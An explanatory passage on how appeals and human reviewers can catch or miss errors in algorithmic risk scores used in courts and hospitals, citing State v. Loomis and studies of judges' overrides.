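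Appeals can correct some errors much better than others. In the earlier example, the score flags 500 people in group A, 200 of whom would not reoffend. Suppose 40 of the 500 have a mistake in their file, such as someone else's conviction. A reviewer with the court records can find and fix those mistakes. But nobody can reliably pick out the rest of the 200 in advance, because on paper they look like the people who will reoffend. The court can reduce the harm to them only by changing the threshold, the inputs or what happens to people the score flags.

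If only 10 of the 40 people with a mistake in their file appeal, and the reviewer corrects all 10, the appeals process will look perfect while missing three-quarters of the mistakes. The court should therefore also check a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

Reviewers also need relevant information that the score lacks. A hospital's doctors could see their patients' records, yet their review barely changed the racial make-up of the care programme that used cost as a stand-in for illness. The judges who outperformed the algorithm used facts such as mental illness and ability to pay well. Defendants and applicants need a chance to supply such facts before the decision takes effect, because a successful appeal can't undo time already spent in jail. A warning that a score may be unreliable, like the one Wisconsin requires after *State v. Loomis*, doesn't give the judge these facts.

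Finally, the organisation should record every override, the reason for it and what happened next, then compare the results by reviewer and by group. If a reviewer's overrides usually make decisions worse, the organisation could show that reviewer where they go wrong or limit their discretion. It could give more discretion to reviewers who improve on the score. Comparing reviewers at the same release or approval rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, would keep the organisation from mistaking leniency for poor judgement.
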